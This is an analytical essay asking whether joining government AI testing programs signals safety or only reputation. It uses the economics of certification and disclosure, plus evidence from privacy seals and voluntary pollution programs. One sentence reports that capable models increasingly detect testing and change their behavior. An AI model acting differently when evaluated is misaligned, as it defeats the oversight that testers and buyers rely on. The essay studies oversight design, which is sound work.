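# Does taking part in government AI testing become a reputational signal detached from safety?

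## Government AI testing programs and what taking part could signal

In a government testing program, a public body examines a firm's product or supervises a trial of it. Such programs for general-purpose AI are only a few years old. The two best-known testers are the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which began as an "AI Safety Institute". Joining is mostly voluntary, and outsiders often learn that a firm has joined without learning what the testers found.

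Microsoft's announcement in May 2026 is typical. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company announced agreements with both bodies to test its frontier models (the most capable models of their day) and assess their safeguards. It called rigorous testing essential to "building trust and confidence" and promised to share what it learned, but it reported no findings. A hospital purchasing officer choosing between Microsoft's model and a competitor's would learn from the post that Microsoft is willing to let government specialists look at its models. Whether the officer would also learn anything about the model's safety depends on who can enter such a program, what the testers examine, who sees the findings and whether a product can fail.

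### Four kinds of program

In pre-deployment testing, evaluators get a model before the public does. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and developers take part by signing an agreement with the center, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did that May. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The evaluators study capabilities and risks that bear on national security. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. NIST mentioned no pass mark, so a model can do badly in these tests but cannot fail them, and it mentioned no duty to publish. It expects the testing to lead to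 "voluntary product improvements".

The United States opened another channel for pre-deployment testing in the summer of 2026. President Trump ordered it in June, and his order directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how results would be released. Only participating companies would see the framework, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework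 under wraps*, 2026) and Fortune (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, so outsiders must rely largely on the companies to find out. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the secrecy on technical grounds, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Buyers could also easily mistake the label "covered frontier model" for a distinction, when a model receives it for being good at hacking, which is a reason for caution.

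A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial with selective entry, in which a firm offers a new product on a limited scale with a regulator's guidance and sometimes relief from rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one called AI Live Testing. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, an applicant must show a well-developed product, some testing of its own and plans to deploy within months, and a panel picks roughly five to ten firms a round. The firm carries out the live test itself. The FCA and its contractor Advai review the firm's methods beforehand, evaluate the findings jointly with the firm afterwards, and keep confidential information confidential. The closest a firm can come to failing is being removed by the FCA, which can end its participation at any time, for instance if the product proves immature.

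FCA (2026) named the eight firms in the second round, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. They began testing in April 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so the names are public many months before any results. The evaluation is meant to judge the initiative, and readers may not learn anything from it about a particular firm.

*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires European Union member states to have at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly, in operation by August 2, 2027, but firms don't have to take part. A firm that does agrees on a plan with the authority. The authority helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can permanently stop a trial if no effective mitigation is possible. At the end, it writes an exit report, which is made public only if both sides agree.

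Open vendor benchmarks work on nearly the opposite principle. NIST compares face recognition software from vendors around the world. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), vendors cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the vendor's name. A vendor can withdraw without any record only until NIST receives its software. Vendors may quote their results if they add that these "do not constitute an endorsement". The test's name has since changed, but the procedures for taking part have not, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in 2025.

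NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, one of these evaluations, was free and open to developers worldwide. NIST publishes error rates and sets no pass mark, though a vendor can still publicly rank last. Its rules allow developers to submit software that is not on the market, so a good score may belong to a prototype.

In July 2026 NIST extended this approach to other AI models. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a program open to anyone who accepts its rules. NIST keeps the test data hidden so that no model can have trained on the answers. It says it will publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The first tasks involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), curating human genome data and recognizing public safety events in images. These tasks test competence, and a buyer would learn little about safety from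 a high score on any of them.

A firm that wants to do regulated business must apply for legal authorization. The authority examines whether the firm meets the legal requirements, and a firm that fails stays out of the market. The decision is normally public, even when the file behind it is not. The FCA has both testing and authorization. It expects firms to hold any authorization their business requires before they join AI Live Testing, and the trial does not replace that authorization. American frontier models face no comparable federal requirement. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, expressly gives no authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

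### Tests, audits, certificates and licenses

Companies' announcements tend not to distinguish clearly between tests, verification, audits, certificates and licenses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. A test is an evaluation in this sense, and it can measure a property without anyone having decided what level is acceptable. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product or firm meets a stated standard. A license is permission that a firm legally needs before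 it can act.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry (CAISI had become CAISSI by autumn 2026). Running a model on such a benchmark is a test, and it produces a score. An auditor would also check whether the product on sale blocks dangerous requests as the developer claims, and whether managers followed the company's own policy when they approved the release. A certifier would need an agreed maximum score. A licensing authority could stop the release. The word "partnership" is also ambiguous, since Scale contributed a benchmark through this one.

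Accurate test results can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues point out, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. A press release about joining a program does not become outdated in the same way.

The FCA states that AI Live Testing does not cover auditing, technical certification or compliance with other frameworks. A firm that used its place there to tell customers that the regulator had certified its AI would be safety-washing, which means presenting a product or firm as safer than the evidence shows. But a firm can also state every fact correctly and still profit from a misunderstanding. If its audience infers too much from its association with a public body, the firm can gain a halo, meaning trust, money or sales beyond what the findings justify.

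### Three claims that can come apart

The suspicion that government testing has turned into a badge bundles together three claims:

1. Outsiders reward participation, the bare fact that a firm joined.
2. The reward does not vary with the findings.
3. Participation does not predict safer products.

Participation is a detached signal only if all three are true. If outsiders pay no attention to it, firms may boast as they please and nothing follows. If the reward rises and falls with the findings, buyers are using the test much as its designers hoped. And if participants really do have safer products, a buyer who looks no further than the list of participants is lazy but right on average. (There could still be a halo in that last case, because buyers may overrate a small difference.)

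To show that firms are rewarded for taking part, a researcher could compare the funding, sales or share prices of participants with those of similar firms that did not join, or show buyers two descriptions of one product that differ only in a mention of the test. Similar firms are hard to find because participants may have differed from other firms before they joined, which is called a selection effect. The FCA, for example, admits firms with mature products, and investors might have favored those firms anyway. Contract terms could also provide evidence. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, many public and private buyers of face recognition treat a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" where they do not require one outright. This is an impression rather than a count of contracts, but if it is right, having a NIST score has some value apart from how good the score is.

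Researchers can study whether the reward for taking part varies with the findings only where findings differ and outsiders can see them. In face recognition, for example, they could check whether vendors near the top of NIST's tables win more contracts than vendors near the bottom. When the findings on a frontier model stay secret, the reward is almost bound to be detached from them, because investors cannot respond to a result they have never seen. However, a developer may publish a good result or delay a launch after a bad one, and investors can react to either. Selective publication would then mislead researchers, because the reward would seem to follow the findings in general when it followed only the favorable ones.

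To test whether participation is linked to safety, researchers need a measure of safety from outside the program, such as later incidents or scores in an independent test, and a group of firms that stayed out. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if all of them join, careful and careless alike (economists call this pooling), there is no comparison group. Incident counts can also mislead, because a firm under scrutiny may report more of what goes wrong. If participants do turn out to be safer, the reason may be that safer firms are more likely to join (a selection effect) or that joining makes firms safer (a treatment effect). A buyer can rely on the difference in either case, but a government that wants its program to make products safer needs to know whether joining caused it.

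### The case that joining means something

Joining can have drawbacks for a developer. A developer that works with CAISI often gives officials a version of its model with the safeguards off, and under the June order it may give the government access weeks before its first trusted partners get it. A firm that expects testers to find something embarrassing has some reason to stay away.

Those discoveries can also improve the product. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment testing by CAISI and UK AISI identified safety issues that developers addressed before release, and they suggest that the prospect of outside review may lead firms to invest in safeguards earlier. If so, the public would get a safer model even if the findings remained secret. Careful firms may also be more likely to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible developers will bear the costs of assessment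 while less cautious rivals make similar claims for less money. This worry makes sense only if responsible developers are overrepresented among those who volunteer.

This is a serious argument, and the repaired flaws are its best evidence. They show that testing improved particular models, but not that participants' models are safer than others, since a firm outside the program may have found and fixed similar flaws with its own staff. Brundage and colleagues call for audits with deep access and conclusions that outsiders can read, which is more demanding than participation. They concede that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The argument that the burden of taking part deters careless firms is stronger where a firm must expose an unreleased model or see its name beside a poor score. Where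 joining takes little effort and the findings stay private, a careless firm has little reason to stay away.

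## The economics of certification: when joining a program tells outsiders anything

A buyer who cannot inspect a product has to guess which kinds of firm would have joined a testing program, and how many of those firms are careless. Economists have studied this problem since 1970. Their examples are mostly used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit, but their models give fairly exact conditions under which outsiders can learn anything from a firm's decision to join.

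### Why buyers look for signs of quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars, whose owners learn over time whether they are good or "lemons", while buyers cannot tell the difference. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

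Akerlof worked out a case in which nothing sells. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because more sellers leave and the average car is again worth only three-quarters of the asking price.

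According to Akerlof, guarantees, brand names, licenses and certificates can reduce the problem, but a certifier has to be credible. Employers who distrust a school's grades will pass over its able students along with the rest.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. It argues that a firm that pays for safety teams and outside attacks on its own systems cannot charge more for the result, because buyers hear the same language from firms that do much less. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and relies on investors' assessments of themselves. Still, one would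 expect investors who care about safety but can't judge it to look for a shortcut, and a firm's association with a government is an obvious one.

### When joining separates careful firms from careless ones

Outsiders can treat participation as a sign that a firm is careful only if careless firms find it harder to take part. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but the abler workers need half as much effort to get the same amount of it.

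If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, a less able worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1 and so doesn't get it, while a more able worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain and does. The employer's belief that educated workers are worth more turns out to be true. But if the employer asks for only 0.8 units, the less able workers also come out ahead, so everybody gets the education, which is called pooling. The employer then finds that educated workers are only average and stops paying them 2. In this example, the requirement has to be between 1 and 2 units to separate the groups.

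For a testing program, the corresponding condition is that the burden of joining must outweigh the reward for unsafe firms but not for safe ones. If joining takes six months of lawyers' time whether or not the product is safe, the program will separate firms by wealth rather than safety. The extra burden on unsafe firms has to come from the testing itself, for example from a published failure, a delayed launch or repairs that the testers require. A program with no pass mark and confidential findings removes most of these burdens, leaving the embarrassment of having officials see the problem and the risk that they act on it later.

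Spence adds in a footnote that a signal's cost can be linked to one kind of ability and not to another. This matters for AI because the best-known testing programs concentrate on national security. A developer whose model readily helps hackers may have reason to avoid these programs, but giving patients dangerous advice is no such reason. A hospital would therefore learn little about the safety of a model's medical advice from its developer's decision to join.

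In Spence's job market model, employers also eventually see how well each worker performs and revise their beliefs. But a company that buys an AI system because the government tested it may never find out whether the system was safe or the company was just lucky. If serious failures are rare, buyers could be wrong for years about the developers that take part in testing.

### What a rational buyer should conclude

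Bayes' rule gives the probability that a participant is safe:

P(safe | joined) = P(joined | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(joined)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(joined) is the share of all firms, safe and unsafe, that join. Suppose half of 1,000 firms are safe, and 90% of the safe firms and 30% of the unsafe firms join. That makes 450 safe participants and 150 unsafe ones. A participant therefore has a 450 ÷ 600, or 75%, chance of being safe, compared with 50% for a firm the buyer knows nothing about.

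If 95% of safe firms and 90% of unsafe firms join instead, there are 475 safe participants and 450 unsafe ones, and the probability that a participant is safe falls to 51%. Joining is then almost worthless as evidence, because nearly all firms of both kinds join. Staying out is more informative. Of the 75 firms that do so, 50 are unsafe, so a firm outside the program has only a 33% chance of being safe. Outsiders can use this only if they know which firms stayed out, and the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined its program.

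Joining can even be evidence that a firm is unsafe. If 30% of safe firms and 90% of unsafe firms join, perhaps because unsafe firms need a good reputation more, a participant has a 25% probability of being safe. The online privacy seal TRUSTe is the best-known suspected case of this. All these percentages are invented, and there are too few frontier developers to estimate the real ones precisely. The arithmetic still shows that a buyer can't infer anything from a high rate of joining among safe firms without also knowing the rate among unsafe firms.

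Test findings add a second piece of evidence. The 600 participants in the earlier example, each safe with a probability of 75%, could take a test that safe firms pass 90% of the time and unsafe firms pass 20% of the time.

| What the buyer knows | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Probability that a firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| It joined, result unpublished | 450 | 150 | 75% |
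| It joined and passed | 405 | 30 | 93% |
| It joined and failed | 45 | 120 | 27% |

A published pass raises the buyer's probability from 75% to 93%, and a published failure lowers it to 27%. If nobody publishes the result, the buyer has to assign the firm 75% whether it passed or failed.

### A reward is not proof of a mistake

A buyer who pays more for participants in this example is reasoning correctly. A firm that failed collects as much as one that passed, but the buyer could not have done better with the information available. So evidence that outsiders reward participation regardless of test results doesn't by itself show that anyone was fooled. Higher funding for firms that entered the UK's fintech sandbox wouldn't show it either, because investors might have drawn a fair conclusion from the regulator's choice of firms.

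The 75% example also falls short of a detached signal, because participation still predicts safety.

A true halo requires outsiders to overestimate what joining shows. Suppose half of all firms are safe, and 95% of safe firms and 90% of unsafe firms have joined. The probability that a participant is safe is then about 51%, so buyers who still believe it is 75% are too high by about 24 percentage points. Buyers could make this mistake by taking "tested" to mean "passed", or by relying on outdated information. A program may attract careful firms in its first year and everybody else by its third, but keep the reputation it gained from the first group.

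To tell a halo effect from a reasonable inference, a researcher needs to know both how safe participants are and how safe outsiders think they are. A jump in a company's share price measures neither directly, and it could reflect something other than safety. An investor may expect a company that works with government testers to win more federal contracts, or may treat admission to a selective sandbox as a sign that the product is nearly finished. Such an investor could be right to pay more for the shares even if participation were no evidence of safety. A buyer who does care about safety may then mistake the higher share price for evidence that the product is safe.

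Even if buyers reason perfectly, hiding test results is unfair to the safer firms. Without the results, buyers assign a firm a 75% probability of being safe whether it passed or failed. If they saw the results, they would assign 93% to a firm that passed and 27% to one that failed. Firms that passed therefore have a good reason to disclose their results.

### Why silence should be bad news

In theory, this reason is enough to produce full disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three"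 and charged more. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should expect exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well give the true number.

Economists call this process unraveling. In the test above, firms that passed publish their results, so only firms that failed stay silent, and buyers correctly infer that a silent participant has a 27% chance of being safe. With finer grades, the best firm publishes first. The next-best firm then has to publish to avoid being grouped with those below it, and so on down to the worst.

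Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavorable, so his best response is to disclose everything relevant. If this argument held for government testing, secrecy would hardly matter, because buyers would read every unpublished result as a bad one.

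This result holds only under demanding conditions. One, which Milgrom stated explicitly, is that the buyer must be able to notice when the seller is concealing something. Apple buyers can do this easily because they know the seller has counted the apples. With AI testing, buyers may not know whether a result exists, because the tests may have covered an earlier version, run out of time or never produced a clear answer.

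Suppose that only half of the 600 participants in the example end up with a usable result, and that outsiders can't tell which half. Firms that passed publish their results, while those that failed stay silent, as do the 300 with nothing to report. A silent participant then has about a 65% probability of being safe, far above the 27% for a firm known to have failed. Even buyers who reason perfectly can't distinguish the failed firms from those without a result.

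A firm may also lack permission to publish. An EU sandbox's exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, so a buyer who never sees one cannot tell which side refused. A developer would presumably need official consent before quoting its score on the classified hacking benchmark that President Trump ordered. If no participant may publish, buyers learn nothing about a firm's result from its silence, and the probability stays at 75% for all of them. A firm with a bad result is better off under such a ban than under a rule that lets it choose, because buyers can ask a firm that is free to publish why it hasn't.

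A published result can fail to inform people who do not understand it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review studies in which unraveling stops because buyers are unaware of a rating, pay no attention to it, misunderstand it or draw naive conclusions from its absence. Patients, for instance, may still believe their hospital is above average when it has published no score. The problem is harder for AI because a buyer needs to know how often an unsafe model would pass. If unsafe models pass 80% of the time rather than 20%, a pass raises the probability of safety only from 75% to 77%. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. This would raise the pass rate of unsafe models by an amount that outsiders cannot see.

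Publication also has costs. Dranove and Jin cite the standard result that only sellers above some level of quality will disclose when disclosure is costly. In AI, disclosure may hurt candid firms most. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a map of them, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues put it, while a competitor that says little avoids that risk. A careful developer might therefore stay silent, and its reasons would look the same to outsiders as a careless developer's.

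Milgrom also considered partial disclosure, where a buyer can take in only a few of the data and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Buyers in the model are not deceived, because they assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item they were shown. To avoid being misled by an AI company's announcement, a reader would have to be just as suspicious and know roughly how many tests the company could have mentioned, which is a lot to expect of a hospital purchasing officer.

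Forcing firms to publish everything would remove some of these excuses, but it could also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads firms to collect less information, and they give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer that had to publish every government finding might decline the test. This is the best economic argument for keeping some results confidential, at least while joining remains voluntary. It assumes that the developer or the government will use the confidential results to make the product safer, because buyers will not benefit from them in any other way.

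### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models the certifier as a profit-maximizing monopolist rather than a neutral party. Lizzeri found that, in a class of markets, such a certifier reveals only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, yet still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

A certifier can earn more from vague certificates than from exact ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that products range evenly in value from $0 to $100 and each seller knows its own product's value. If the certifier publishes exact values and charges $25, sellers with products worth less than $50 stay out, because they can sell uncertified for $25, the average value of uncertified products. The other half pay, so the certifier earns $12.50 per seller in the market, the most it can earn with exact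 values and a single fee.

If the certifier instead publishes only a list of its clients, and buyers assume that any seller not on the list is worthless, every seller wants to be on it. Buyers pay $50, the average value of all products, for any certified product, and the certifier can charge sellers nearly all of that. It earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing new. Sellers with the best products would prefer that it publish exact values, but they cannot credibly prove their products' value on their own.

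This equilibrium depends on buyers believing that outsiders are the worst firms, and that belief goes untested because there are no outsiders. Competition among certifiers can also break the equilibrium, since Lizzeri showed that it can lead to full revelation. Quesada and Peyrache note in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* that when buyers are risk-neutral, the certifier in this kind of model cannot increase the total surplus, so its fee comes out of other people's gains.

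In Lizzeri's model, sellers cannot change the quality of what they sell. When sellers can improve quality, as AI developers can, a certifier has more reason to be informative, because sellers will invest in quality only if buyers will notice. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then raises quality, though to a lower level than if buyers had full information. A bare list of participants gives a developer a market incentive to join but no further market incentive to improve. Any effect of participation on safety therefore has to come from what the testers tell the developer in private.

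A government certifier does not need to maximize fees, so it lacks Lizzeri's motive for vagueness. But a voluntary program needs volunteers, which gives it another reason to be vague. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2014) studies a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public, and finds that it too should withhold part of what it measures. In one example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs a firm 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply, because for the rest the gain in reputation would be smaller than the cost. If it publishes only "pass", with the mark at 0.5, every firm above 0.5 applies. The public then knows less about the best firms but more about the middling ones, and the average squared error in its estimates of quality falls by about half.

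Actual labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 of the mandatory labels they identified were finely graded. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, whereas its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use. The comparison between voluntary and mandatory labels is suggestive at best because there were so few mandatory ones, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledge that governments may be more likely to mandate a label where quality is easy to measure.

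Their argument justifies publishing a coarse result but not withholding results altogether, because in their model a "pass" still excludes firms below the mark. If there is no mark and joining costs every firm the same, nothing keeps the worst firms out. A government that publishes only a list of participants, on the grounds that firms would not otherwise cooperate, would need a different argument.

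Officials may well have good reason to keep test findings secret. In these economic models the certifier exists to inform buyers, whereas CAISI's evaluators study risks to national security, mainly for officials. A detailed report on how a model helps hackers would itself help hackers. Anything buyers infer from a firm's participation is then an unintended by-product. Unlike a private certifier, a legislature can also make testing compulsory. That removes the need to attract firms with vague grades, but it also removes any information buyers might have gained from a firm's choice to join. If all firms have to take part, the participant's figure in the worked example drops from 75% to 50%, and buyers depend entirely on the findings.

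Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, compare a profit-seeking certifier with a regulator that wants as much information as possible to reach the market. The profit-seeker's design leaves some sellers uninformed about their own products, so sellers with bad results can stay silent and pass as uninformed, much like the failed firms above. The regulator prefers a less precise test that more sellers take, because unraveling then leads them to disclose their results. For a government that tests AI, this suggests that a simpler test whose result most developers would publish could inform buyers better than a more thorough test whose result goes unpublished.

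*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers private reviewers who check whether an AI company follows its own published rules for managing severe risks. The company could then disclose nothing, acknowledge that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. In the paper's "minimalist" version, the company publicly acknowledges the review and need not delay anything if the reviewer finds that it broke its rules. In a "more ambitious" version, it publishes the overall result. Publishing the result corresponds to the move from 75% to either 93% or 27% in the worked example. The paper lists a false sense of security among the dangers of an inaccurate review, but a bare acknowledgment could produce one even if the review were accurate.

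Even with a published result, buyers would not know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to go with audit results. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply. At the highest, the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. Attaching a level to a result would let buyers see when a pass depended largely on the company's word, though it would not give them the error rates they need to apply Bayes' rule.

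## Environmental programs and privacy seals: whether better firms join

AI has few independent measures of performance that cover both participants and other firms, but such measures exist for factories and websites. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of toxic emissions from manufacturing plants, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary program. Software can also visit half a million websites and record how they treat people who sign up.

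### When weaker firms join

TRUSTe, a private organization, sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

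The sample was about 529,000 of the sites that were, according to a large US internet provider, the web's most popular. Edelman judged them with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. The software also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed being a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

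Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. The seal was therefore evidence that a site was untrustworthy, though weak evidence, since almost 95% of the sites with a seal behaved well.

TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with web forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin.

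A stronger objection is that Edelman and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe required a privacy policy and a way to unsubscribe, but it didn't limit how much email a site could send. One member, Maxmoolah, had a policy that let it share addresses, and a single test registration led to 485 emails a week. A site like that could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail Edelman's test. Edelman replied that users treat a seal as a general sign of good business practices. If so, his test fairly measured whether sites with the seal met users' expectations, but not whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

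TRUSTe rejected the finding while the study was still a draft. According to TRUSTe (2006), 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both accounts could be true, because a program can improve every member and still have below-average members if they were bad enough when they applied.

Edelman also examined a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a service of the Better Business Bureau. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate among other sites, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with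 the seal were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy, but this difference is not significant either. There is no clear evidence that the stricter seal attracted worse sites, but three untrustworthy sites are too few to show that it attracted better ones.

Weaker firms were also overrepresented in Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after accidents such as the Union Carbide plant disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association required all its members to adopt a set of principles and more than 100 management practices, but let each member decide how far to cut pollution.

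King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using EPA data for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

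In 1990, larger firms, better-known firms and firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. Many had presumably belonged to the association for years, so their membership doesn't show that they wanted to hide poor performance. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996, when they knew that Responsible Care came with membership, also had worse scores than those that stayed out. King and Lenox suggest that a shared standard can work as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell firms apart. They also say that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

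### Whether members improved faster

A firm with a bad record may join a program because it wants to improve, and outsiders would then be right to give it some credit. King and Lenox found no sign of this in Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable nonmembers, by about 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, but that method depends on the few firms that joined or left, so it reveals little about long-standing members. They concluded that the program had probably not helped its members improve faster, and were cautious about claiming that it had slowed them down.

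The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions nevertheless fell by nearly half over the years King and Lenox studied. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by roughly 11 percentage points among nonmembers but only about 2 points among members. Someone who compared only members before and after might have credited the program with the improvement. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the program did some good, but people still couldn't tell from membership which firms were getting cleaner.

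The EPA's 33/50 program is a closer parallel to government AI testing because a public agency ran it. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set a numerical target and could leave without penalty (Vidovic and Khanna 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). Those that joined got favorable publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about technology. The EPA said that participation was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that it would neither go easy on companies that joined nor single out those that didn't.

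The EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was three years older than the program, so the total included cuts that companies had made before the program began. Between 1988 and 1990, participants had also reduced their releases by more than other companies. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* points out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required some of the later cuts anyway. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which uses 33/50 as a case study, argues that evaluations tend to overstate what voluntary programs achieve, partly because firms choose whether to join.

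Economists who tried to correct for firms' choice to join disagree about 33/50. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, made this correction for firms in the US chemical industry and found that participation led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Participation also raised firms' expected long-run profitability but lowered their current return on investment, which suggests that they did more than sign up.

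Vidovic and Khanna looked at individual plants instead. They studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, and 126 of these plants had made their own commitments. Between 1991 and 1995, the committed plants cut their releases by 46.3% and the others by 42.8%. After adjusting for past emissions and for the kinds of plants that tend to commit, they found no significant effect of participation. But every plant's parent company had joined, so the study would have missed the effect if companies responded by cleaning up all their plants.

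Even the raw comparison depends on which companies are counted. Across the EPA's full list, 1,287 participating companies cut releases by 41.8%, and 6,143 others by 30.4%. Among the publicly traded companies that Vidovic and Khanna analyzed, participants cut releases by 42.4% and nonparticipants by 43.6%.

*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also used plant-level data, but found that participants reduced releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when the analysis relied on whether the parent company had joined. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of this work included plants whose parent companies had never joined. This may partly explain the disagreement. Penn State researchers later analyzed 8,670 plants in 11 industries and found that participants and nonparticipants differed little in average pollution overall. Only the major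 polluters in the program reduced their emissions relative to plants outside it.

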